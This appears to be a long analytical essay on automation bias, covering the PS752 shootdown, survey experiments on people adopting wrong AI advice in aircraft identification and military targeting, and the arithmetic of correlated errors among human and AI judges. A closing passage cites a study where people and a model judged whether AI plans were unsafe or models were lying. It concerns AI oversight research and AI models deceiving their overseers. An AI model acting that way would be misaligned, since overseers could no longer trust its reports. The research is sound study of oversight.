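| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation | Iran's reading of the recorder |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile | Iranian reports; security cameras |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground | Iranian reports; security cameras |

Hajizadeh said the operator had "10 seconds to decide". In the timeline, 43 seconds passed between the classification and the first launch, including 20 seconds after the reported message. Perhaps he meant only the final part of the decision. Even 43 seconds is short for a crew that believes a cruise missile is coming. The Tor-M1's range is 12 to 16 kilometres, which a missile flying at 240 metres per second would cover in about a minute. Crews also know that an attacker usually strikes the air defences first, so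 they may be killed if they fail to stop a real missile.

### A launcher with the wrong heading

A launcher's radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle, and the system adds the vehicle's heading to get a compass bearing. If the stored heading is wrong by 105 degrees, every bearing on the screen is wrong by the same amount. An aircraft to the south-east, on a true bearing of 130 degrees, would appear to the south-west, at 235 degrees.

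According to Iran's final report, the launcher was misaligned, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport, to the south-east, appeared to be arriving from Iraq, to the south-west. The Government of Canada accepts that a misalignment was likely and would have had this effect. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's earlier *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) had put the misalignment at 107 degrees. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed that the factual report also gave the airliner's false bearing as 56 degrees on its map and 52 in its text. These discrepancies are too small to affect the explanation.

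The wrong heading greatly weakened direction as evidence. If the heading had been correct, an approach from the south-west might well have had a likelihood ratio of 20, since missiles from Iraq would come that way and departing airliners would not. But the error made airliners leaving the airport appear in the south-west and would have made missiles from Iraq appear somewhere else, so the true likelihood ratio was probably below 1. An operator who did not know of the fault would still treat the direction as strong evidence of an attack. Iran's military had rated departures from the airport as low-risk, but on this screen they looked like traffic from the side it considered most dangerous.

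Missile experts told the Government of Canada that the fault should not have affected the system's readings of the aircraft's speed or climb. An airliner climbing after take-off does not fly much like a cruise missile approaching a target. But the investigators could not establish how precisely this launcher displayed height, or whether the operator checked it. The Tor-M1 also has a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, though glow near the horizon can interfere with it. Some models can send IFF queries, but Russian equipment may use a different radio band from the one airliners answer on. If no airliner could have replied, the lack of a reply was not evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

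A trusted alert can also make contrary evidence count for too little. Suppose the operator gives the direction a likelihood ratio of 20 and notices that the aircraft is climbing, which is twenty times as common among airliners as among missiles. If direction and climb are independent, their combined ratio is 1. That is above a threshold of 0.9, so the operator should still fire. If the operator thinks the alert has only an even chance of being true, the threshold is 1.9, and the climb is enough to keep the operator from firing on the airliner.

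It is therefore hard to say whether the operator showed automation bias. The screen showed false information, but nobody outside Iran knows whether there was readable evidence of a climbing airliner alongside it. Expecting an attack could have led the operator to the same decision.

### The message that did not arrive

Iranian procedure required the operator to get the coordination centre's approval before firing. According to Iran's final report, the operator sent the target's details, received no reply, and fired without permission. If the link had failed, the silence was no evidence about the aircraft, because the operator would have heard nothing whether it was a missile or an airliner. The rule was sensible because it required the operator to hold fire when no approval came. The alert may have made the rule much harder to follow, because the operator would have expected a missile to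 arrive before the reply did.

The Government of Canada could not confirm that anyone sent the message or that the communications failure happened. Such a failure should have affected other launchers too, but Iran never said that it had. If the link did fail, the investigators think overload was more likely than jamming. Either the network lacked capacity for the extra traffic from the high alert, or the people receiving the messages had too many to process.

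The operator fired again 13 seconds after the first detonation. Many air-defence crews launch two missiles in quick succession and then look at the result, but this operator seems to have looked at the first result before deciding to attack again. Missile experts told the investigators that the operator could probably have kept either missile from hitting by cutting off its radar guidance in flight. A correction would therefore have been useful even after a launch, but none came. Iran reported that the second missile failed. Canadian analysts found from the video that it appeared to detonate, but they could not determine how much damage it did.

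### What Canada and Ukraine dispute

Iran and Canada agree that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a threat, and the Government of Canada found no evidence that anyone planned or ordered the attack. They disagree about how much of the failure occurred above the operator in the chain of command.

In July 2020, Iran traced the disaster to the alignment mistake. Its report, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, said the mistake "initiated a hazard chain". The final report added that the crew had introduced the error by moving the launcher 100 metres at 4.54 a.m., and had then left it on standby until 6.07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. The Government of Canada doubts this account because so short a move would not normally require a crew to realign the system, and a unit expecting an American attack was unlikely to sit on standby for more than an hour. Its investigators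 think the launcher was more likely operating throughout.

Four airliners left the airport between the move and Flight 752's departure, the last at 5.39. If Iran is right, the launcher was on standby for all four, so Flight 752 was probably the first departure its crew saw after the heading went wrong. If Canada is right, the crew probably watched four harmless airliners appear from the same false direction. They should then have learned to give the direction less weight, and their commanders should have noticed that the launcher's bearings disagreed with their own.

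Canada's version is more plausible for a unit on its highest alert, but it is an inference, because Iran did not give Canada's investigators access to the launcher's recorders. The investigators also infer that the crew and its commanders must have discussed the earlier flights, because Iran's procedure required it. Such discussions would help explain why the crew did not fire at any of them, but would make the commanders' failure to correct the heading harder to understand.

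Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit, except for the operator's actions. Transport Canada's *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* argues that their work exposed gaps in the international rules for investigating air accidents. In a statement, the Prime Minister of Canada called Iran's account "disingenuous, misleading, and superficial". Ukraine's foreign minister called the final report "unilateral", "selective" and "deceitful", according to the news site IranWire. Iran rejected Canada's findings, according to Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight*.

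Ukraine and its airline also dispute Iran's suggestion that the airline should have followed events on social media and judged the danger for itself. At 3.40 a.m., the US Federal Aviation Administration had banned American carriers from Iranian airspace, citing the risk of "miscalculation or misidentification". Ukraine was not on the distribution list for that notice, and the airline received no warning from Iran. The Government of Canada found no Iranian notice about the danger around Tehran issued before the flight left. Canada's case is strong on this point, because only Iran knew where it had put its launchers and what orders their crews had.

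Both governments had a stake in the findings, because Iran's investigators worked within the ministry that oversees its airports and Canada was preparing to seek reparations. Video shows the missile launches, but the main evidence for the misalignment and the missing message is Iran's own account.

### Why alerts spread faster than their cancellation

One suspicious detection is enough to trigger an alert, but cancelling it requires someone to establish that there is no missile, which may mean checking several radars and waiting for the time of impact to pass. By then the alert has gone to every unit at once, and people have repeated it by voice to others not on the original list. The cancellation has to reach all of them, and even then they may still believe the alert, as some warship crews have.

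An alert can also slow its own correction, because crews on alert report more contacts and ask for more decisions over the same links that must carry the cancellation. If the Government of Canada is right about overload in Tehran, the heightened alert helped cut the operator off from the people who could have identified the airliner.

Officers also have good reason to delay, because cancelling a true alert may get people killed, while passing on a false one may cause some disruption. If cancelling a true alert is ten times worse than keeping a false one, an officer should keep it in force until the probability that it is true falls below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. An alert that headquarters considers 80 per cent likely to be false would stay in force. If the launcher's crew hears only that the alert is in force and treats it as certain, they will conclude from a reading of 20 that the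 contact is 69 per cent likely to be hostile. With the headquarters estimate, they would have put the probability at 30 per cent.

The crew may also take the lack of a cancellation as confirmation. That would be reasonable if headquarters cancelled false alerts promptly, but if headquarters is slow or the network is overloaded, silence is weak evidence that the alert is real. Repeated alerts are also weak evidence if they all come from the same faulty source.

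Tehran's commanders had evidence against an attack. The Government of Canada lists 15 arrivals and 8 departures at the airport between Iran's missile attack and Flight 752's take-off. If 1 contact in 10 had been hostile, the chance of 23 harmless contacts in a row would have been about 9 per cent. The time that had passed was also evidence, because a cruise missile flying at 240 metres per second covers 500 kilometres in about 35 minutes. Hajizadeh did not say when the network issued its alerts, but any warning of a missile launched from that distance would have been out of date well within an hour.

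## How often people adopt wrong advice from a machine

Nobody can know whether the operator outside Tehran would have held fire if the screen had shown the airliner in the right place. Experimenters can come closer to answering such questions by giving many people the same task, randomly choosing who receives wrong advice, and counting how many follow it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task that involved watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable, and those without it did better. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce (omission errors), and some followed its wrong instructions (commission errors) even though other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them. These errors occurred under controlled conditions, and students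 watching gauges are in a very different situation from soldiers identifying aircraft.

### Ten aircraft, nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by matching three features to a guide: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip, and the shape of the tail. The survey went like this:

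1. Respondents practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. They then identified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Part of the aircraft was hidden, and in the last five rounds one feature could be missing altogether.
3. After each first answer, a "team member" offered an identification. This was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which had either undergone extensive testing and training or was "still undergoing" it.
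4. Respondents kept their first answer or changed it. In about one round in nine they received no advice and could not change anything.

Chance decided whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. Respondents did not know this.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was well tested, they switched most often for the human analyst, but when it was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

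Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on people's background in AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with a little background to rely on the machine most, because these people would think they understood it without knowing its limits. The results fit this expectation, with the predicted rate of switching after AI advice rising from 20 per cent for people with the least background to 25 per cent in the middle, then falling to 16 per cent for those with the most.

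The right-hand end of that curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The effects are also small. In the rounds with AI advice, difficulty, the practice score, the description of the aid and respondents' personal characteristics together explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in switching.

Switching an answer is also not always a mistake. The average respondent identified 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Better evidence comes from the switches that Horowitz and Kahn found either corrected an error or created one. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of these switches that corrected an error rose from about 50 per cent for those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. This suggests that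 background helped people tell good advice from bad, at least when they were unsure of themselves.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

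The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the matched public. They were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. Among the public, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They counted a commission error when someone changed their answer to match wrong advice from the AI. Cadets did this in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. But the rates are about twice as high in a second analysis in the same paper, at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

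The two sets of figures are based on different trials. The first covers 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public. If 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, there would be about 520 trials with advice, so the 516 must include those in which the AI was right. Including them halves the rate, because they contain no wrong advice to follow. The second analysis uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and attitudes to and background in AI. It covers 870 trials instead of the expected thousand or so, probably because some respondents answered "I don't know" to the attitude questions.

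Even the higher figures understate how often people gave up a correct answer. Some respondents had already chosen the wrong label before the AI suggested it, so they had nothing to switch from. The paper does not give the accuracy of first answers in these rounds, but practice scores allow a rough estimate:

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong label | 20 | 143 |
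| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials in which the AI was wrong (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Share who switched when the AI was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Of these, trials with a correct first answer, if people did as well as in practice | 199 | 414 |
| Share who gave up a correct answer | 10% | 35% |

The last row is closest to what people usually mean by adopting wrong advice, but it is also the least certain. If the public had improved to 70 per cent by the time of the test, their rate would be about 26 per cent instead of 35.

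The most relevant figure for an air-defence commander is how often the person and the machine end up agreeing on the wrong label. On the same assumption, this happened in about 31 per cent of the cadets' trials with wrong advice. In three-quarters of those cases the cadet had made the mistake before seeing the advice, so only better aircraft recognition would have helped, not greater resistance to the AI.

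### Are people really more averse than biased?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. They conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

The aversion scores of 44 and 45 per cent mostly show that people seldom changed their answers. The researchers counted aversion whenever the AI was right and the respondent did not switch, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse. Someone who ignored all advice would score about 50 per cent, because the advice was right in about half the trials.

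The practice scores again allow a rough estimate of how often people really rejected correct advice. If cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of their 229 "averse" trials. That leaves about 30 real rejections, or 6 per cent of all their trials. The same calculation for the public leaves about 300, or 19 per cent. Small changes in the assumptions would change these figures considerably, particularly for the cadets. But the two groups may have differed greatly in how often they rejected good advice, despite their nearly identical scores, and the cadets may have been better at avoiding both errors.

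The researchers partly concede this, noting that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They also point out that they could not measure omission errors, in which people miss something because the machine gave no advice. Every respondent who could revise an answer had just received advice.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' result, but their analysis gives this explanation little support. After the adjustments, being a cadet lowered the odds of following wrong advice by about 60 per cent, while neither respondents' AI background nor their attitudes to AI had a detectable effect. If knowledge of AI protected people, better-informed respondents should have made fewer of these errors, whichever group they belonged to. However, the index of AI background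 is crude and may miss what cadets learn.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. West Point selects its students, and the cadets may have taken a military task more seriously than members of the public filling in an online survey. The public also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, while the cadets took it in 2025. Matching wings and tails doesn't depend on the year, as the researchers argue, but people's willingness to accept a computer's answer could well have changed in between.

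The cadets changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still in training (4.6 per cent), while the public barely distinguished between the two. (These rates are about half those in the paper's summary table, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of trials with the AI and 6.1 per cent with the human analyst, and the public in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Much of the apparent deference to machines in this task may therefore be ordinary willingness to take advice.

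### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest experimental study of military personnel. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real decision-support system for choosing targets. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. This finding seems at first to contradict the fear of automation bias.

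*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is evidently the same study, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when collateral damage was high and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for often assuming that people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny.

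His criticism is fair, because many of those scholars had no data. But by his account, the experiment measured willingness to approve a strike, and nothing in his account or the abstract suggests that some strikes were right and others wrong. The question in the project's own description, from the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, is likewise whether personnel will defer more to AI or to human analysts. An experiment of that kind measures how willing people are to follow a source, so it cannot show how often they follow wrong advice.

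If the real system picks worse targets than human officers do, officers who approve fewer of its strikes are showing good judgment rather than algorithm aversion. A gap in approval rates between the two sources also doesn't measure how closely officers examine proposals from either one. Suppose, for illustration, that officers approved 90 per cent of strikes proposed by people and 85 per cent of those proposed by software. They would count as averse to the software but would still approve the large majority of its proposals.

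More detailed explanations raised approval of the software's strikes to the same level as approval of the human officers' strikes. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on whether the strikes were right, because a detailed explanation can also make a wrong target more convincing.

The study casts some doubt on the common prediction that soldiers will trust a targeting system more than a human colleague simply because it is a computer. The cadets' near-equal response to human and AI advice also counts against that prediction. The source of the advice may matter less than who is judging it. A reader's summary of the paper's tables, posted in the comments at Schneier on Security, lists vengefulness towards the enemy, conservative politics and being male among the factors associated with more approvals. If this second-hand summary is accurate, part of the variation had nothing to do with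 the machine.

### Why a better aid can let more errors through

In the aircraft experiments, half the advice was wrong. No armed force would deploy an aid that unreliable, and people may find a reliable aid's errors harder to catch because they are rare.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a finding from Lyell and Coiera's 2016 research review that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid of constantly high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that higher accuracy increases automation bias, but the aids also differed in consistency. An aid whose accuracy sometimes drops gives users repeated reminders to check it, which an aid with the same average accuracy but random failures might not do.

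Effort is one reason to expect the effect. Let *e* be the share of the aid's labels that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches a wrong label, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when it saves more than it costs:

*check when e × d × L > c*

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 90 per cent of wrong labels, and an uncaught error does as much harm as losing 200 minutes of work. If the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a check saves nine minutes on average, more than the two it takes, so the operator should check every label. In 1,000 labels there are 50 errors, and 5 get through. If engineers improve the aid so that it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a check saves only 1.8 minutes, so the operator stops checking and all 10 errors get through.

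The better aid has doubled the number of uncaught errors even though the operator behaved sensibly. It has also cut the average time per label, counting time lost to both checks and errors, from three minutes to two. An aid that was wrong only 0.4 per cent of the time would solve the problem, because only 4 errors would get through with no checking at all. With these numbers, the problem occurs when the aid's error rate is between about 0.5 and 1.1 per cent, which is low enough that people stop checking but still produces more errors than used to slip past them.

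In air defence, *L* may be the loss of an airliner full of people, which would justify a check even if the aid were almost never wrong. But *c* can also be very large, because a real missile gets closer during the check. The operator also does the checking while other people suffer most of the harm from a mistake, so an operator who is tired or has a long queue of targets may stop checking well before they should.

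In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review annotations suggested by AI. Some participants had to correct any error they flagged, so flagging an error took more work than accepting the suggestion. These participants engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it. Although no lives depended on the annotations, a targeting officer who must write a justification for each rejected target but not for each accepted one faces the same incentive to accept.

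A better aid also makes it harder to know what to do after a check. Suppose an operator choosing between "friendly" and "hostile" is right 90 per cent of the time, the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the operator is right in 18 per cent of all cases (0.9 × 0.2), and only the aid is right in 8 per cent (0.8 × 0.1). When they disagree, the operator should therefore overrule the aid, and will be right about 69 per cent of the time (18/26).

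If the aid is right 99 per cent of the time and the operator 90 per cent, the operator alone is right in 0.9 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.01) and the aid alone in 9.9 per cent (0.99 × 0.1). When they disagree, the aid is therefore eleven times as likely to be right. An operator who knows this and has nothing else to go on should defer every time, and will then never correct the aid. To catch its errors, the operator needs evidence such as a pilot's sighting or a valid IFF reply, which is much stronger than a general impression.

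This makes it harder to apply the label "automation bias" to the aircraft experiments. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time, and who took "extensive testing and training" to mean 90 per cent accuracy, would have been right to switch whenever the AI disagreed, unless the aircraft's features were unmistakable. Members of the public who were close to guessing had even more reason to switch. They were wrong to trust this AI, but only because the experimenters had made it wrong half the time, which they had no way of knowing. The picture contained evidence against the AI, but many of these respondents had never learned to read it properly, so it is doubtful whether their errors meet Jovchevski and colleagues' test for bias.

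### From a survey to a launcher

The cadet survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody was in danger. It is hard to predict how fear would change the results. Fear and exhaustion could make people defer more, but a frightened crew may readily accept the label "hostile" and doubt the label "friendly", because wrongly believing that a target is friendly could get them killed. They would then seem biased towards the machine in the first case and averse to it in the second. The published percentages combine wrong "hostile" and wrong "friendly" labels, and respondents had no reason to fear one mistake more than the other.

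The order of events probably matters more. Respondents in the aircraft experiments had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and were reminded of their own answer when they decided whether to switch. Air-defence crews usually see the machine's label first. The Tornado's symbol marked it as a missile from the start, so the crew had no earlier judgment of their own to defend. People who have already given an answer have looked at the evidence and tend to stick to what they decided. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how often people accept a label that appears before they have formed an opinion.

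The experiments also leave out boredom. An operator may spend whole watches looking at correct labels and see only one wrong label in months. At 50 labels a shift and 99.9 per cent accuracy, an error would appear once every 20 shifts on average. Respondents who received AI advice in four or five rounds could expect to see about two errors. Long, uneventful watches seem most likely to produce omission errors, which the aircraft experiments could not measure.

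People may also be more careful when they know researchers are observing them. A commenter at Schneier on Security raised this point about the Israeli experiments. Their results seem hard to reconcile with press reports, summarised in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), that analysts in Gaza approved targets in about 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think such reports are probably wrong. Even if the reports are right, they are compatible with the experiments, because an officer can prefer human intelligence when comparing cases in a survey and still approve a machine's targets quickly when there are hundreds of them.

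The Australian Army Research Centre describes the pessimistic view that soldiers who can blame the technology when things go wrong will take less care to prevent mistakes. Soldiers may follow the system's advice to avoid blame, or reject it if they expect to answer personally for a strike, but survey respondents faced neither pressure.

Training and orders can outweigh all of these factors. Cadets were free to adjust their trust in response to a sentence about testing, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to engage early and trust the system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the organisation would be at fault. They suggest testing this in laboratory experiments with teams.

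Until someone does, the comparisons within these experiments are more useful than the rates. Because cadets were randomly assigned, there is good reason to believe that the description of the adviser changed what they did, and that it would do so for similar people doing a similar task. But the experiments are no basis for expecting Patriot or Aegis crews to adopt 8 per cent of wrong labels. Their rate could be much lower, because they know the aircraft and have other sensors, or much higher, because the label comes first and is nearly always right.

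## Why agreement between person and machine can be weak evidence

The officer who decides whether to fire usually cannot see whether the operator has copied the machine's label. The officer knows only that the system has labelled a contact hostile and that the operator agrees. That agreement may be strong extra evidence or may add nothing, depending on how the operator reached it.

### What a second opinion adds

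Suppose a machine labels 90 per cent of hostile objects hostile, but also 10 per cent of harmless ones. Its "hostile" label has a likelihood ratio of 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Suppose an operator working alone has the same rates. If their errors are independent, both call a hostile object hostile 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and a harmless one hostile 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 81.

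Now let the operator copy the machine half the time and judge alone otherwise. When the operator copies, every false alarm by the machine becomes a joint one, so both are wrong about 10 per cent of harmless objects. When the operator judges alone, both are wrong about 1 per cent. The average is 5.5 per cent. For hostile objects, the same averaging gives 85.5 per cent, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is 85.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 15.5. If the operator copies a share *c* of the time, the ratio is:

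*likelihood ratio = 9 × (0.9 + 0.1c) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9c)*

The last column of this table applies Bayes' rule to a sky in which 1 contact in 10 is hostile:

| How often the operator copies | Both wrong about a harmless object | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Chance that the contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 81 | 90% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 43 | 83% |
| 35% | 4.2% | 20 | 69% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 15.5 | 63% |
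| Always | 10% | 9 | 50% |

By the rough estimates given earlier, cadets in the aircraft experiments switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about 10 per cent of the time, and matched members of the public about 35 per cent. Even the cadets' rate nearly halves the value of agreement as evidence, because joint false alarms are so rare between independent judges that this much copying almost doubles them.

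Copying the machine's label does harm because it removes objections. When an operator disagrees with a "hostile" label, the two opinions cancel out, even if that operator sometimes copies. But an independent operator objects to 90 per cent of the machine's false alarms, one who copies half the time objects to 45 per cent, and one who always copies objects to none. The same arithmetic applies to a witness who confirms a face that police software has picked out.

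A high rate of agreement between an operator and a machine could reflect either copying or skill. In this example, independent judges agree on 82 per cent of contacts, and an operator who copies the machine half the time agrees with it on 91 per cent. But two independent judges who were each right 99 per cent of the time would agree on 98 per cent. To distinguish copying from skill, a commander would need to know how many of the machine's errors the operator catches.

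### Two honest judges with one source

A machine and an analyst can make the same mistakes without any bias if they rely on the same source. Suppose both use the same photograph or building record for each building, and this source would mislead anyone about 5 per cent of harmless buildings. Each also makes enough mistakes of its own to raise its false alarm rate to 10 per cent. Both are then wrong about 5.3 per cent of harmless buildings. If they still recognise hostile buildings independently, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 15.4, almost the same as when the operator copied the machine half the time.

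Adding more analysts would not help much, because the source they share would still mislead all of them on 5 per cent of harmless buildings. The likelihood ratio of a unanimous verdict can therefore never exceed 20 (1 ÷ 0.05), compared with 81 when two judges with separate sources agree.

In the 2003 loss of the F/A-18, matching reports from two Patriot batteries made officers more confident that they were seeing a missile. If the jet itself set off both reports, as Central Command found, a flight path that met the missile criteria at one battery could easily have met them at the other. The second report was some evidence against a fault in the first battery's radar, but little evidence that the criteria were right. Agreement can be even weaker evidence if a data network delivers one sensor's report by two routes.

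Poor images can also lead people to the same wrong answer. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. When the distortion was moderate, people tended to misread the same pictures and often chose the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "false leads", in which the distortion hides the real object but suggests a particular alternative. With heavier distortion, people made more mistakes but agreed on them less.

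A slightly blurred image may be more dangerous than a very poor one, because analysts looking at the poor one would at least disagree. The computer models made some of the same mistakes as people, but people's errors resembled each other's more than they resembled the models'.

### The effective number of judges

Statisticians summarise this loss with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err on the same objects. Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same *r*. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single judge. For *m* independent judges it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

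*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Five analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 count as 5 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.9 independent analysts. A hundred of them count as about 2.5. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.5 and hiring more analysts of the same kind soon adds almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise concluded that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

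The formula is a rough guide to how much evidence a unanimous verdict provides. If an operator copies the machine half the time, their errors correlate at 0.5, and the formula gives a value of 1.33 judges for the pair. Measured by likelihood ratio, their agreement is equivalent to about 1.25 judges, because 9 to the power 1.25 is close to 15.5. The formula is also less reliable when errors correlate much more strongly between some pairs of judges than others, or when one judge is far more accurate than the rest.

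### How much AI models' errors overlap

Most recent measurements come from language models answering written questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that better models no longer make simple mistakes, and most of the questions they still get wrong have a plausible wrong answer.

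In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1 per cent. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

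Kohli also estimates that ten people count as four to six independent judges on such tasks. This estimate is probably too high, because the majority's answer was correct by definition, so a misconception shared by most people would not count as an error.

A group of judges can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting did not reveal which one. Voting sometimes works better, as in *SynthAVE* (2026), where a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions checked product labels for online shops and outperformed every member despite their shared errors.

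These studies disagree about whether a second supplier helps. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten openly available models choose the better of two answers, and found that changing the model family, the instructions or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. An army that buys a second system from another company may therefore gain some independence, but it would have to measure how much.

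### How much people's errors overlap with the machine's

People share fewer errors with AI models than the models share with each other, at least when the people work without the models' help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI system's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Committees of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The committee and the model were both wrong on 22 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been 13 per cent.

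The table compares these results with those for groups of models. The effective numbers for the two pairs and the correlation for the ten judges come from applying the formula to the published figures.

| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI models (Shi and colleagues) | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| A committee of people and an AI model (Shi and colleagues) | 0.41 | 1.4 |
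| Nine AI judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten AI judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | about 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-one AI judges (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Much of the human advantage disappeared when people saw a model's suggestions first. In one version of the task, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without showing which it favoured. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent. But on the items Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, they scored 20.6 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for people without help. On the items it got right, they scored 7.3 percentage points higher than people without help.

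These figures imply that the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6. A person who had seen the suggestions therefore added about as little independent evidence as a second model would. A commander looking only at overall accuracy would not notice this. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison was observational, so it does not prove that the suggestions caused the change. They also compared people's answers with ones the model gave separately, which may have differed from the suggestions people saw.

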